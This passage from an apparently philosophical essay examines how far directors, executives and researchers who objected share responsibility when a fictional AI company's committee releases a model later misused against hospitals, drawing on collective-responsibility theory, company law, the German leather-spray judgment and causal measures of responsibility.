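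List keeps enactors and designers and adds an authorising role, which covers directors, owners, shareholders and sometimes even regulators. He does not count membership alone as a role, and he holds people responsible only to the extent that they played their roles knowingly and voluntarily. The two accounts combine as follows.

| Role | Ana (director, voted no, stayed) | Ben (executive, voted no, ran the launch) | Chloe (researcher, objected, kept working) |
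|---|---|---|---|
| Enactor | No, as she challenged the release and did not carry it out | Yes | For the training, but not for the decision to release |
| Authoriser | Not of this release, but perhaps of the system that produced it | Not of this release | No |
| Designer | Yes, if the board set the committee's rules; also by staying | Perhaps, if he shaped the safety review; also by staying | Only by staying |
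| Member | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she had some real influence |

Protest has a limited effect on their responsibility. All three objected, so they cannot be accused of standing by in silence, unless Ana and Ben should also have walked out and broken the quorum. Their no votes mean that they did not authorise this particular release, but it remains open whether someone who agrees to decide by vote is responsible for the result. Objecting does not change their responsibility in the other roles.

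Ana's oversight of the company as a director may matter more than her vote. Managers could soften a safety warning before the committee read it. If the board knew of this practice and tolerated it, she has something to answer for that she could not have put right by voting no. Ben's position is worse, because he carried out the decision he had opposed. Chloe carried out an earlier decision, to train the model, and how much that matters depends on what she knew then about the company's plans for releasing it.

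### The individualist objection

Individualists hold that only human beings can be morally responsible. Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, grants for the sake of argument that groups can be agents, but denies that holding only individuals responsible leaves any responsibility unassigned. On this view, if a harm results from somebody's wrongdoing, we should blame that person. If it doesn't, the victims may deserve help or compensation, but there is no blame left to place on the group.

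His example is a university committee deciding whether to give a lecturer a permanent post. The votes follow the pattern in the table above, with research, teaching and service as the three tests. If the committee votes on each test, she gets the post, and a rival can complain that no member wanted to appoint her. If it votes directly on the appointment, it turns her down, and she can complain that a majority thought she passed each test. Szigeti concludes that the committee is not to blame in either case, because we don't usually blame an agent when every available option was equally open to criticism. The losing candidate might still have a claim to another chance, because something unrelated to merit decided the outcome, as a coin toss would have.

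This works well for the university but less well for an AI company, because releasing a dangerous model, which may kill people, is a worse mistake than holding back a safe one, which costs money and delays its benefits. The company could easily add a rule that it releases a model only if a majority of the panel also favours release. It would then sometimes accept all three grounds for a release and still refuse it, an inconsistency most people could live with.

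Szigeti rejects blaming whoever wrote the committee's rules, since no set of rules escapes the paradox. But the people who write a release policy can choose in which direction it will err. If they knew of the problem and left out the extra vote, they can be criticized as designers. This undermines his reason for thinking that nobody is to blame, though it supports his larger claim that we can manage without blaming the group. Another feature of the example does the same: the three members can presumably see that the company is about to release a model they all oppose. If none of them speaks up before the release, each becomes a negative enactor, and there are then individuals to blame.

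Members' responsibility may also depend on which of the panel's findings was wrong. Philosophers have used these paradoxes to argue that a company can be responsible when none of its members is. In *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, Hindriks (2009) argues that these philosophers have paid too little attention to how we judge individuals, especially people who assess the relevant reasons badly. Suppose the attack succeeded because the safeguards failed. Members A and C had both said the safeguards worked. If they had misread the test results, or had not bothered to ask for them, they would have made the mistake that the release depended on, even though both opposed the release.

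So a dissenter can argue sincerely against a release and still be partly to blame for it, because they got a different question wrong. An investigator who asked only who supported the release and who opposed it would not discover this.

A more recent objection comes from Moen (2024), who argues in *Against Corporate Responsibility* that members, by acting strategically, control what a group comes to believe and are therefore responsible for what it does. On the panel, for example, the model passed each test by a single vote, so any member, though seemingly powerless, could have stopped the release by voting no on a test that she thought the model had passed. Member A could have pretended to doubt the safeguards.

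But the members could use this veto only by misreporting what they believed. Collins holds that members of a group that ought to aim at the truth have a duty to vote as they believe, and there is a strong case for this in a safety review. If reviewers regularly shaded their findings to get the result they wanted, nobody, including the next panel, could rely on those findings. Someone who sees the wrong result coming should say so openly before resorting to a false vote. The hidden veto did give the members more control than the example first suggested, but it would be harsh to blame them merely for voting honestly.

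Collins takes a middle position. She thinks a group's duties are more than the sum of its members' duties, because only an organised group can reliably coordinate people in the way a complicated rescue requires. But she argues that whenever a group fails in a duty, some member has failed in one too. When a group ought to do something, each member ought to use her role, as appropriate, to help bring it about, whether or not this is in her job description. If a university ought to sell its shares in fossil-fuel companies, its lecturers should use their positions to push for that.

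This duty does not extend to actions that betray the member's role. Collins imagines a lecturer whose university will sell its shares only if a competitor does. She could win the competitor over by promising to wreck her own university's student ratings. Perhaps she should, if enough is at stake, but she would not be acting *as a member* of the university, because she would be betraying her role in it. An AI researcher who presses her managers to delay a model is doing her duty as a member, but she would need some other justification for secretly sabotaging the training run.

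Failing in such a duty is not always blameworthy. An executive may reasonably but wrongly believe that her colleagues won't do their part, and so not do hers. Collins would say that the executive failed but has an excuse. Collins's position is therefore less severe than it sounds, because it allows that a company can fail without any of its members being to blame.

Collins's account is hardest to accept when every member did all that anyone could reasonably ask. She concludes that the group then had no duty, because it could not have done better. A company too badly organised to notice a danger would seem to escape the duty to avoid it. Collins replies that somebody probably failed earlier, when founders or managers set up the organisation without proper checks. If nobody did, people still acquire duties afterwards to reform the group or even disband it. In the hospital case, this means that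 Ana and Ben still have duties after voting no. Once the attacks have happened, they should use their positions to find out how the warning was softened and to stop that from happening again, whether or not they were at fault.

### Does blaming the company let people off?

Blaming the company can also shield its members from blame. If an investigation ends with a finding that "the company" failed, the five who voted yes may avoid having to answer for their votes.

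Critics worried that holding companies responsible would let individuals escape blame. Pettit answered that they had not explained how this would happen, and he saw no reason why individuals should have more chances of escape than they would otherwise. In principle he is right, because blame is not a fixed quantity that the company can use up. On his account, an enactor answers for his own act whatever the company has to answer for. In practice, though, a prosecutor with little time might accept a large fine from the company and never work out who edited the warning. That would be a reason to investigate individuals as well, not to excuse the company.

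Pettit thinks that never blaming groups is the greater danger, because people could then pursue a bad end together and arrange matters so that none of them was fully responsible. Szigeti has a good answer, which is that anyone who deliberately does this is individually to blame for doing it. But that answer doesn't cover organisations that gradually become sloppy without anyone planning it, as the ferry company may have done.

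For those cases Pettit offers a practical argument. Adults treat children as responsible before they fully are, partly because this helps them become responsible. Blaming a badly run company may similarly give its members a reason to build the checks it lacks. List wants to act before a disaster happens. He proposes licensing powerful organisations in high-stakes fields only if they can show that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. A ferry company that could not show this would not be allowed to carry passengers. Under such a rule, an AI company might have to prove that an evaluator's warning reaches the decision-makers in the evaluator's own words, and that they can act on it.

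Another worry is that companies treated as persons will demand the rights of persons. Szigeti points to *Citizens United*, the decision in which the US Supreme Court lifted a ban on corporate funding of political advertising. List replies that a group can be responsible without having the rights of a person. Groups have no experiences, he argues, so they do not matter in themselves and should have only those rights that serve the people and animals who do. On this view, we can blame an AI company for a release without owing it the freedom of speech that a citizen has.

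Punishment is a harder problem. Some critics argue that holding a group criminally responsible is redundant if individuals deserve all of the blame, since the law can punish them directly, and unfair if they don't, since the penalty then hurts people who did nothing wrong. A fine large enough to matter would probably cost Chloe money if she holds shares in the company, and Dev, the evaluator who wrote the warning, might lose his job. Pettit regards a share in the group's responsibility as a burden that comes with belonging to it. That is easier to accept when the burden is a fall in the value of one's shares than when it is guilt, and easier to accept for a director like Ana, who had a say in how the company was run, than for an evaluator whose warning the managers rewrote.

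## Does voting no clear a member of the group?

On Pettit's account, Ana, the director who voted against the release, shares responsibility because she belongs to the company. The philosopher Seumas Miller would hold her responsible more specifically for taking part in the vote. Miller, like Szigeti, is an individualist, so Ana can't answer his argument by denying that companies are agents.

### Miller's argument

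A joint mechanism is a procedure that turns what several people do into one decision. Two friends who toss a coin to settle a dispute use one, as does a committee that counts votes. Miller (2018) points out in *Joint Epistemic Action* that people can take part in such a procedure without aiming at its result. When Smith beats Jones in an election, the people who voted for Jones took part but were not trying to elect Smith.

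Miller thinks they still shared one aim with Smith's supporters, because everyone who votes in good faith wants whoever gets the most votes to win. He calls this a collective end, meaning an aim that each person has, but only if the others do, and that they can achieve only together.

1. The release vote was a joint mechanism, and Ana took part in it in good faith.
2. Everyone who takes part in such a vote in good faith has the end that the company does whatever wins the most votes.
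3. The release won the most votes, so when the company released the model, the seven voters achieved an end that they all shared.
4. People who act together towards a shared end are jointly responsible for what they do, if it is morally significant and other things are equal.
5. Ana is therefore jointly responsible for the release.

The fourth step comes from Miller's *Collective Moral Responsibility as Joint Moral Responsibility*. In *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations*, Skerker (2013) reports that Miller applied the argument to the losing side of a vote in a 2001 book, and rejects it. Joint responsibility here means that each voter is responsible for the release, on condition that the others are too, and not for a share of some total.

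Step 2 is more plausible than it may sound. If Jones's voters cared only about Jones winning, it would be hard to explain why they let Smith take office. In *Joint Political Rights and Obligations*, Miller (2015) counts accepting the result of a legitimate process among citizens' joint obligations. If enough people refused often enough, winning a vote would no longer make anyone the legitimate holder of an office.

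The problem lies between steps 3 and 5. Ana wanted the company to do what the majority chose, and the majority chose the release, but it doesn't follow that she wanted the release. Whether she is responsible for it anyway seems to depend on what she had agreed to let the vote decide. Two friends who toss a coin to choose a film do nothing wrong, whatever the result, but if they toss it to decide whether to rob a shop, they have done something wrong before it lands. If they then rob the shop, the one who hoped for the other result has a poor excuse.

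So Miller's argument is strongest if a company committee should never have decided such a question by majority vote. Some critics of the AI companies believe this about the companies' most dangerous models. But somebody has to decide about ordinary releases, most of which carry some risk, and a vote among informed people is a reasonable way to do it.

Miller also thinks that the main purpose of voting in a democracy is to make the result legitimate. A company vote can do something similar, because a five-to-two decision after a debate looks better considered than an order from the chief executive. Ana helps to make it look that way by attending. She is lending her reputation to a formality if the committee approves whatever the managers want, but her attendance does more good if the committee sometimes blocks a release.

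Miller's reasoning gives Ana a stronger defence than the five steps suggest. He imagines a university committee like Szigeti's, whose only available procedure is flawed and wrongs a candidate. He holds the members responsible because they could have declined to take part. But if the procedure gives most candidates a just result, and refusing to take part would be worse, the members are jointly responsible for wronging the candidate but not culpable, because they did the right thing all things considered. By the same reasoning, Ana could be responsible for the release without being to blame for it, but she would have to show that sitting on the committee was better than staying off it.

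### Skerker's reply

Skerker uses "responsible" to mean culpable, so part of his disagreement with Miller may be about what the word means. The rest is about what an outvoted member was trying to do.

He imagines an executive who lobbies passionately against a policy, votes against it and loses. It seems false to him that she voted so that the majority would get its way, as if she had only been curious about what it wanted. Her aim was for the company to adopt the policy she preferred, provided it did so by a fair vote. If she owned the company, she would impose that policy without a vote. She wants a majority to vote her way only because she wants the policy, so fairness is a condition on how she pursues her aim. In the same way, Ana aimed to stop the release by fair means, and she failed.

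Skerker admits he can't prove this description is the right one, since there is usually another plausible way to describe someone's aims. He thinks that looking only at the effects of taking part, such as helping to make up the quorum, instead of at aims would give a dissenter no clear guidance, because by staying away she would also give up her chance of winning.

He therefore adds an argument that should work even if Miller has described Ana's aims correctly. If wanting the majority's choice carried out made her culpable, she could avoid culpability by voting while secretly planning to defeat any result she disliked. Skerker calls someone who does this a subverter. A vote works only because people who would like to press their own interests agree to hold back if they lose. The subverter relies on the others to hold back but exempts herself, which is unfair to them and violates the duty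 of fair play. Ana therefore had a duty to accept the result. Nobody can reasonably blame her for doing her duty, so accepting the result can't by itself make her culpable.

Ana could also have avoided responsibility by never joining a committee. In many organisations this would mean staying in a junior post or not joining the organisation at all. Skerker takes this as a further sign that Miller is wrong, because even good organisations can do serious harm, and a conscientious person would have to be wary of joining any important one. This argument is less convincing for a frontier AI company. Nobody needs a seat on its board, and it seems sensible to consider the worst the company might do before accepting one.

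The argument from fair play succeeds, but it establishes less than Skerker may want. Committee members owe fair play to one another. The hospital patients were not members, had no vote and never agreed to be bound by the result. Just as a promise to a friend does not entitle anyone to injure a stranger, an understanding among seven colleagues can't settle what any of them owes to people outside the committee. The argument shows that Ana should not secretly undo the vote, but not that she has done enough for the patients.

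The duty also applies only if the vote was fair. Miller similarly holds that voters need not accept an election result if the process was flawed. In the invented case, managers had softened the warning that Dev, the evaluator, wrote for the committee. Ana didn't know this when she voted, so she had good reason to accept defeat. If she found out before the launch, she could demand another vote on the original warning without being a subverter, because she would be trying to make the procedure work properly. She could not appeal to fair play to excuse saying nothing once she knew.

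Skerker agrees with Miller about the winning side. He holds each of the five who voted yes fully, though not solely, responsible for the release, provided they understood what they were voting for and had no other excuse. It would be wrong to give each a fifth of the responsibility, because each used all the power the company gave them to bring the release about, and presumably would have chosen it if deciding alone.

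### Is a catastrophic risk grave enough to override the vote?

Skerker makes an exception to the duty of fair play: committee members need not abide by a fairly made decision if the chosen action is "so heinous that its gravity trumps the fair play duty". He doesn't say how heinous the action must be, or whether the risk of something terrible can count or only the certainty of it.

An ordinary disagreement about risk can't be enough to justify ignoring a committee's vote. Committees vote on risks because their members disagree about them. If anyone who thought a risk was too high could ignore the result, the vote would decide nothing, and members who thought the company was too cautious could ignore it too. Given what Ana knew, the hospital case was probably an ordinary disagreement. The committee's papers described misuse as possible, and five colleagues who had read them thought the release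 was worth the risk.

A release that might kill everyone, however, can in principle meet Skerker's exception, even if the catastrophe is unlikely. About eight billion people are alive, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all of them amounts to eight million expected deaths, which no duty of fairness to six colleagues could outweigh.

The dissenter has to rely on her own estimate, which might be wrong. Nobody can check it against a record of past AI catastrophes, and someone who wrongly believes a model will kill everyone feels just as justified as someone who is right. She is better justified if she has evidence that her colleagues could not reasonably dismiss, such as tests in which the company failed to contain the model. Insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI have reported results of roughly this kind. It also matters whether the harm would be permanent. If a bad decision is reversible,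 the committee can correct it at the next meeting, and a member who loses the vote can try again.

The exception can also make things harder for a dissenter. Once fair play no longer requires her to accept the result, she can't use it to defend having done so. If Ana had told the committee that the release might end civilisation, and then accepted defeat as calmly as she would on a routine decision, people could fairly ask why she did nothing more. They might conclude that she didn't believe her own warning. Whether she would have had to resign or go public depends on further considerations.

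### Does blame require an intention to contribute?

Skerker and the philosopher Tracy Isaacs share a more general reason for clearing Ana. As Skerker presents her view, blame for a group's action depends on intending to contribute to that particular action. Everyone in a group formed to achieve a single goal has this intention. The senators who stabbed Julius Caesar all joined in order to kill him, so one who inflicted only a minor wound is as responsible for the assassination as the rest. A company is different because it can act without some members' knowledge and even, as in the three-member panel example, against every member's wishes. Like List and Pettit, Isaacs holds the company itself responsible for what it does, but she denies that membership alone makes a person responsible for a particular act.

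The five who voted yes resemble the senators because all five wanted the release and used the committee to get it, while Ana used the committee to try to prevent it.

Skerker's later chapter, *Individual Responsibility for Collective Action*, compares two mechanics. Archer repairs trucks for a militia because he wants to take part in its genocide. Baker services helicopters on an aircraft carrier without being told where they are going, and one of them bombs a hospital. In Skerker's view, Archer is as responsible for the genocide as the killers are, while Baker, as a typical member of an organisation, answers only for his own contribution. Baker has two excuses, that he didn't know about the bombing and that he didn't intend it. Ana has only the second, because she knew exactly what the committee was deciding.

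Lack of intention is a weak defence on its own. A committee member might skip the papers, care little and let the others decide. He doesn't intend the release any more than Ana does, but he is plainly more to blame for it. Skerker thinks that a leader who carelessly orders subordinates to do work they were never trained for is more culpable than they are for the resulting harm, even though the leader intended no harm. Committee members who could have objected and didn't bother should be judged in the same way. Ana's intention helps her because she acted on it by trying to stop the release.

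### What the law requires of an outvoted director

US company law handles outvoted directors mainly by looking at the minutes. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states have adopted, contains the usual rule in section 8.24(d). Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Director presence assent to action taken* (2005), which enacts it, a director who is present when the board or one of its committees takes an action counts as having agreed to it unless she does one of the following:

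- objects at the start of the meeting, or promptly on arrival, to holding it or doing business there
- has her dissent or abstention entered in the minutes
- gives written notice of her dissent or abstention to the person chairing the meeting before it ends, or to the company immediately afterwards.

A director who voted in favour can't claim to have dissented or abstained. The New Hampshire and Massachusetts corporations statutes have almost the same wording. Under the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Presumption of assent* (2023), voting against a proposal is explicitly not enough. The minutes must show the vote, or the director must promptly submit her own dissent for the record.

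The rule requires very little of Ana. She would not have to give reasons, try to persuade anyone or warn people outside the company, and a recorded abstention would protect her as well as a recorded no. The rule makes sense as a way of preserving evidence, because years after a disaster every director has a motive to remember having had doubts, and a note made at the time is harder to invent than a memory.

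The statute also applies only to directors at meetings of the board or its committees. Ben, the safety executive who voted no alongside Ana, is not a director. A release committee that includes executives may not legally be a committee of the board. The statute could therefore cover only one of two people who cast the same vote for the same reasons, or neither.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a narrower recorded-dissent rule in section 174 of its corporation law, which does not cover the release of a dangerous product. The Delaware Code's *Liability of directors for unlawful payment of dividend or unlawful stock purchase* (2025) applies to directors who wilfully or negligently let the company pay an unlawful dividend, or unlawfully buy back or redeem its own shares. For six years afterwards, any one of them may have to repay the full amount to the company,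 or to its creditors if it becomes insolvent. A director who was absent or dissented may be exonerated if she has her dissent entered in the minutes at the time, or immediately after she learns what happened.

Dissent matters in the Delaware cases partly because a company can't otherwise protect its directors. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes a trustee's lawsuit over IT Group, whose certificate of incorporation had freed its directors from liability for breaching their duty of care. The trustee's claims of carelessness therefore failed. But Delaware law does not let a company waive liability for unlawful dividends, so the waiver did not block the trustee's claim over dividends.

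A Delaware director who carelessly votes for a dangerous release may therefore owe her company and its shareholders nothing, whether or not anyone else dissented, because the company waived its claim in advance. The waiver does not make the release harmless or excuse her vote, and it does not cover what she owes the hospital patients, who waived no claims.

### The leather-spray case

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) set a more demanding standard in its *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), a judgment in a criminal case about sprays for shoes and leather. From late 1980 a company received reports that people had fallen ill after using its sprays. They had coughs, fever and trouble breathing, doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs, and some needed intensive care. The company changed the ingredients, but the reports continued.

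On 12 May 1981 the managing directors held a special meeting. The company's chief chemist told them that tests had found no sign that the sprays were toxic and that there was no reason for a recall. The managers unanimously agreed to commission more tests, improve the warnings on the cans, and consider a recall only if the tests found a genuine defect or a demonstrable risk to consumers. The courts counted 38 further cases of harm after that meeting. The company began a recall in September 1983, after the federal health authorities intervened.

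A lower court convicted four managers of causing bodily harm and gave three of them suspended prison sentences of twelve to eighteen months. It also convicted the chemist of aiding the managers by informing them badly. The Federal Court largely upheld the convictions but acquitted the chemist.

The managers had to decide on a recall together, so none of them had the authority to order one alone. The Federal Court therefore required each manager only to use his position to do everything possible and reasonable to get the group to agree to a recall. None of them had made any such effort.

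The court did not let a manager defend himself by saying that the others would have outvoted him. Otherwise, every manager could escape liability by pointing to the equally wrongful inaction of the rest. According to the court, a manager would have escaped liability only if he had done everything possible and reasonable to obtain the right decision.

None of the managers had dissented, so the court did not have to judge one who had fought for a recall and lost. It also declined to say which steps it would have required, since none of them had taken even the first. But "everything possible and reasonable" seems to require more than casting a vote. A manager who was worried about the sprays could have called for a meeting, shown his colleagues the injury reports and proposed a recall. One manager dominated the others so much that a decision against him seemed practically impossible. The court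 said that this did not reduce the others' responsibility, though it might affect what one could reasonably expect them to do.

By this standard, Ana's vote counts in her favour but may not be enough. A court would want to know whether she argued against the release, asked to see the test results behind the warning or proposed a delay. If she did all that and lost, she has a good defence. If she voted no silently because she could see that the other side would win, her position is more like the managers'.

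The managers' duty also continued after the meeting, for as long as the sprays were in the shops. Suppose Ana hears, a few weeks after the release, that criminals are trying out the model on hospital systems. She can't justify doing nothing by saying she already voted no, because she now has new evidence to put before the committee and can ask it to decide whether to withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it far more easily than a manufacturer can recall cans of spray. OpenAI, for example, began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o within days.

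Withdrawal might cost an AI company a lot of money. The German court held that the managers had to put consumers' health before the cost of a recall and damage to the company's reputation. It noted that the sprays brought in only about 6 to 8 per cent of turnover, and said the law might be different if consumers faced only minor harm and a recall could ruin the company. An AI company with one main product could perhaps argue that withdrawing it would be ruinous, but the deaths of hospital patients would not be a minor harm.

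The German test is closer to a moral one than the American rule is, because it depends on how hard the person tried, not on what the secretary wrote down. But a criminal court decides only whether to convict, and a manager who did just enough to avoid conviction could still deserve criticism from the people who fell ill.

### Four ways Ana could have voted

Ana had her no vote recorded. She could have acted in other ways that look similar from outside the company. The table assumes that a Model Act statute applies to the committee.

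| What Ana does | Does she count in law as having agreed? | Did she try to stop the release? | Did she mean to help it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes no, and the minutes show it | No | Yes | No |
| Abstains, and the minutes show it | No | Not by her vote | No |
| Votes no, but nothing records it | Yes, unless she sends written notice in time | Yes | No |
| Votes no on the record, then defends the release in public | No | Yes, at first | Perhaps, later on |

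The statute protects Ana if she abstains on the record, but not if she votes against the release without making sure her vote is recorded. Morally, the order should be reversed, because only by voting no does she oppose a release she thinks is dangerous.

How bad an abstention is depends on the reason for it. If Ana had a financial interest in a competitor, she would be right not to vote. She might also abstain because she can't tell whether the risk is acceptable, although someone who isn't sure that a model is safe usually has a reason to vote for a delay. The worst reason is to avoid having a position on record in case things go badly. Ana would then have passed up a chance to challenge the decision, which would make her what Pettit calls a negative enactor. Abstaining may not make the release any easier to approve. In New Hampshire and Massachusetts, a board acts by a majority of the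 directors *present*, so an abstention leaves the proposal as far from a majority as a no vote would, but it doesn't give Ana's colleagues a reason to reconsider.

With the silent no, Ana did what she should have done in the meeting but left a misleading record. A regulator or the next person to hold her seat might later read that "the committee approved the release" and think that everyone had agreed. This is a failure of accountability, usually a small one unless she kept her vote out of the minutes so that she could deny it later. It doesn't make her blameworthy for the release. A minute recording only that Ana dissented is not much better, because it leaves out the danger she saw.

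Public defence is harder to judge because it can mean several things. Fair play may require Ana to say that the committee made its decision properly and that she will not obstruct it, but not that the decision was right. Miller's outvoted citizens have to treat Smith as the legitimate holder of the office, but they don't have to say that he was the best candidate. A director can likewise accept a release without vouching for the model, and can decline to answer if a journalist asks whether it is safe.

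If Ana does vouch for it, she contributes something new. Two of the convicted managers in the leather-spray case ran the company's sales subsidiaries, and the court did not establish that they had attended the meeting in May 1981. They learned of the decision afterwards, approved it and applied it in their own businesses, and the court found this enough to make them joint perpetrators of the harm that followed. Ana's position would differ, because each manager had authority over sales and could have pressed for a recall in his own company, while she would only be talking. But a hospital's security staff might put off a precaution because a director known for her caution had told them the model was safe.

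A member who voted no and later defends the release may have changed her mind. If her colleagues showed her evidence that the safeguards worked, she can defend the release honestly, and we should judge her as one of its supporters, by how good that evidence was. If she still thinks the model is dangerous but says otherwise out of loyalty, she is deceiving the people it puts at risk. Her recorded vote makes the deception worse because it proves she knew about the danger.

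## Does it matter that the objector could not change the outcome?

Ana, a director who voted against the release, lost by five votes to two, so her vote did not affect the result. She might say that people are responsible only for the difference they make and that she made none, but each of the five members who voted yes could say the same.

Suppose the committee approves a release by a majority of those present, which is four votes when seven are present. If any one of the five who voted yes had voted no, the model would still have passed by four to three. A vote is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it, so none of those five votes was pivotal. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2014) explains that votes are pivotal when an option wins by a single vote. If responsibility required a pivotal vote, nobody on the committee would be responsible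 for its decision. People who wanted to release a dangerous model could even avoid responsibility by finding one more supporter than they needed.

### Contributing without being pivotal

The NESS test avoids this result. Under the test, an act is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for that outcome. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed it in 1985, building on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) imagine three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. Two people could lift the trunk, but all three lift it together. The rescue would still have succeeded if any one of them had not helped. But each walker belongs to a pair that was strong enough to lift the trunk, and neither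 member of that pair could have lifted it alone. Under the test, all three therefore helped to cause the rescue.

The yes votes work in the same way. Any four of the five were enough to approve the release, but three were not. Each yes vote contributed because it belongs to a set of four. The two no votes belong to no such set, because approval never needs a vote against. Felsenthal and Machover (2008) therefore give voters on the losing side a score of zero in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*.

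The conditions must be ones that actually held. Felsenthal and Machover describe a Ms Borgia who poisons Giovanni's mushrooms but fails to poison his wine. He eats the mushrooms, drinks the wine and dies. Drinking the wine was not a cause of his death, although it would have helped to kill him if she had poisoned it. Similarly, if Elif, the engineer who resigned, had written a feature that the company dropped before the release, the feature would not be a cause of the attacks, however useful the attackers would have found it.

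### Did Ana help by turning up?

Ana and Ben, the safety executive who also voted no, counted toward the committee's six-member quorum by attending the meeting. The vote would have gone ahead if only one of them had stayed away, but not if both had, because only five members would have remained. So neither's attendance was pivotal, but each passes the NESS test, because the five supporters and either Ana or Ben made a quorum, and without that sixth person the group would have been one short.

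Ana contributed to the release by attending the meeting where she opposed it, because her attendance helped the committee make a valid decision. This may seem absurd, but it is troubling only if every contribution deserves blame. Braham and van Hees require more than a contribution. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she chose autonomously, her conduct was a causal factor, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

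In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees apply a version of this account to the 2000 US presidential election. George W. Bush won Florida although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes than he did. On the NESS test, even Gore's voters contributed to Bush's victory, because they could have joined Nader's voters and elected Nader. But they were not responsible for it, because voting for Gore was their best way to avoid contributing to it.

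Ana can't use quite the same defence, because she could have avoided contributing by staying away. Her no vote also didn't make the release harder to pass than her absence would have. Either way, it needed four votes from the other six members, and if she had stayed away, one more absence would have prevented the vote. In terms of votes and attendance alone, staying away was at least as good a way of opposing the release.

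If Ana had stayed away, however, she would have lost the chance to question the evidence, propose a delay and argue with her colleagues. She needed to change only two minds to win. A member who stays at home whenever she expects to lose avoids contributing causally to the outcome, but the patients are no safer if the others vote without her. It would be unreasonable to demand that Ana stay away, so she is not to blame for attending. This defence is weaker for a member who attends, says nothing and votes no, because she did not use the opportunity that justified her presence.

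Braham and van Hees add that the answer can depend on how far back an investigator looks. An investigator who considers only the vote may clear a member who voted no, but she may still be responsible if the vote could not have taken place without her agreeing to join the committee. The investigator therefore has to decide which of Ana's choices to examine, and her decision to accept the seat may deserve more attention than her decision to attend the vote.

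### How much did each vote contribute?

The NESS test determines whether an act contributed, but not how much. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a "degree of responsibility" of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act pivotal. An act that is not a cause has degree zero. If one supporter in a five-to-two vote switched, each remaining yes vote would be pivotal, so *k* is 1 and each supporter's degree is 1/2.

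Felsenthal and Machover use a different formula. They calculate the proportion of all combinations of the actual yes votes sufficient for approval in which a member's vote was necessary. In a five-to-two vote, there are six such combinations, five with four votes and one with all five. Each yes vote is necessary in four of the six, which gives 2/3.

| Result | Other changes needed (*k*) | Chockler and Halpern's degree for each yes vote | Felsenthal and Machover's score for each yes vote |
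|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 7–0 | 3 | 1/4 | 5/16 |

Both numbers fall as the majority grows. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), Chockler and Halpern's measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility. But neither number measures blame. Suppose four members of one committee study the evidence for a week and then outvote the other three to approve a release, while all seven members of another committee approve one without opening the papers. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of the four careful members a degree of responsibility of 1 and each of the seven careless members 1/4.

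The numbers are also not shares of a total. The four careful members' degrees of responsibility add up to 4, and the seven careless members' add up to 1.75. Felsenthal and Machover argue that voters do not divide a fixed quantity of responsibility among themselves, so a member can't reduce her own responsibility by pointing to how many others took part.

Ana's attendance shows even more clearly that the degree does not measure blame. Her attendance would have been pivotal if Ben had been absent. Because that is one change, her attendance has a degree of 1/2, the same as each vote for the release. Nobody would seriously blame her as much as the people who voted for the release.

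Chockler and Halpern designed their measure of responsibility to leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. They also define a "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected her act to have, given what she knew. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows who it is. After they fire, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

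The same calculation works for a committee. A member who votes yes and thinks that results of 4–3, 5–2 and 7–0 are equally likely has an expected degree of responsibility of (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 7/12, whatever the count turns out to be. This is fairer than letting her blame depend on how her colleagues voted, but it still does not account for whether she had good reasons for voting yes.

Another of Chockler and Halpern's examples is more useful for judging the five. A doctor gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies of a side effect. The doctor may have the highest degree of responsibility for the death yet not be to blame, if he did not know the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. They add that what he *should* have known may matter more than what he knew. The five had read only a softened warning, but what they should have known may matter more in their case too.

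### Work done before the vote

Neither Elif nor Chloe, the researcher who trained the model, had a vote, but both helped to build the product that the attackers used. If the released model depended on Elif's code, that code passes the NESS test, just as Chloe's training work does. Elif stopped contributing when she resigned a week before the release, but she could not withdraw the code she had already written.

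Passing the test does little to show that someone is to blame, since the company's electricity supplier passes it too. Braham and van Hees discuss a related puzzle about omissions. Someone promises to water a friend's plant and forgets, and the plant dies. It would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, but nobody blames her. We have to decide whose conduct is relevant before we can infer blame from causation, and that is partly a moral question. The electricity supplier had no particular reason to ask what the model could do, while Chloe worked directly on its abilities and came to think that releasing it was dangerous.

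Chloe might reply that if she had refused to train the model, somebody else would have done it.

### "Someone else would have done it"

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observes that most of us are not inclined to take the excuse in his title very seriously. But he thinks it is hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts mainly by their consequences. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of his essay for students, Glover judges acts this way himself and accepts that an act that really makes no difference is not wrong. But he argues that many acts that seem to make no difference do make one.

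Glover imagines a hundred villagers, each with a hundred beans for lunch, and a hundred bandits who each take one bean from every plate. No villager would miss a single bean, but together the thefts leave them all hungry. Each bandit has stolen a hundred beans, so Glover holds that each has done as much harm as if he had stolen one villager's lunch. He contrasts such cases with elections, which have a sharp threshold beyond which extra votes add nothing.

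Training an AI model is more like taking beans than like voting. If a hundred researchers each make a model slightly better at finding security flaws, nobody may notice any one person's work, but the combined improvements may turn a failed attack into a successful one. So Chloe can't excuse herself by saying her part was too small to notice. That doesn't answer her claim that a replacement would have done exactly the same work, though.

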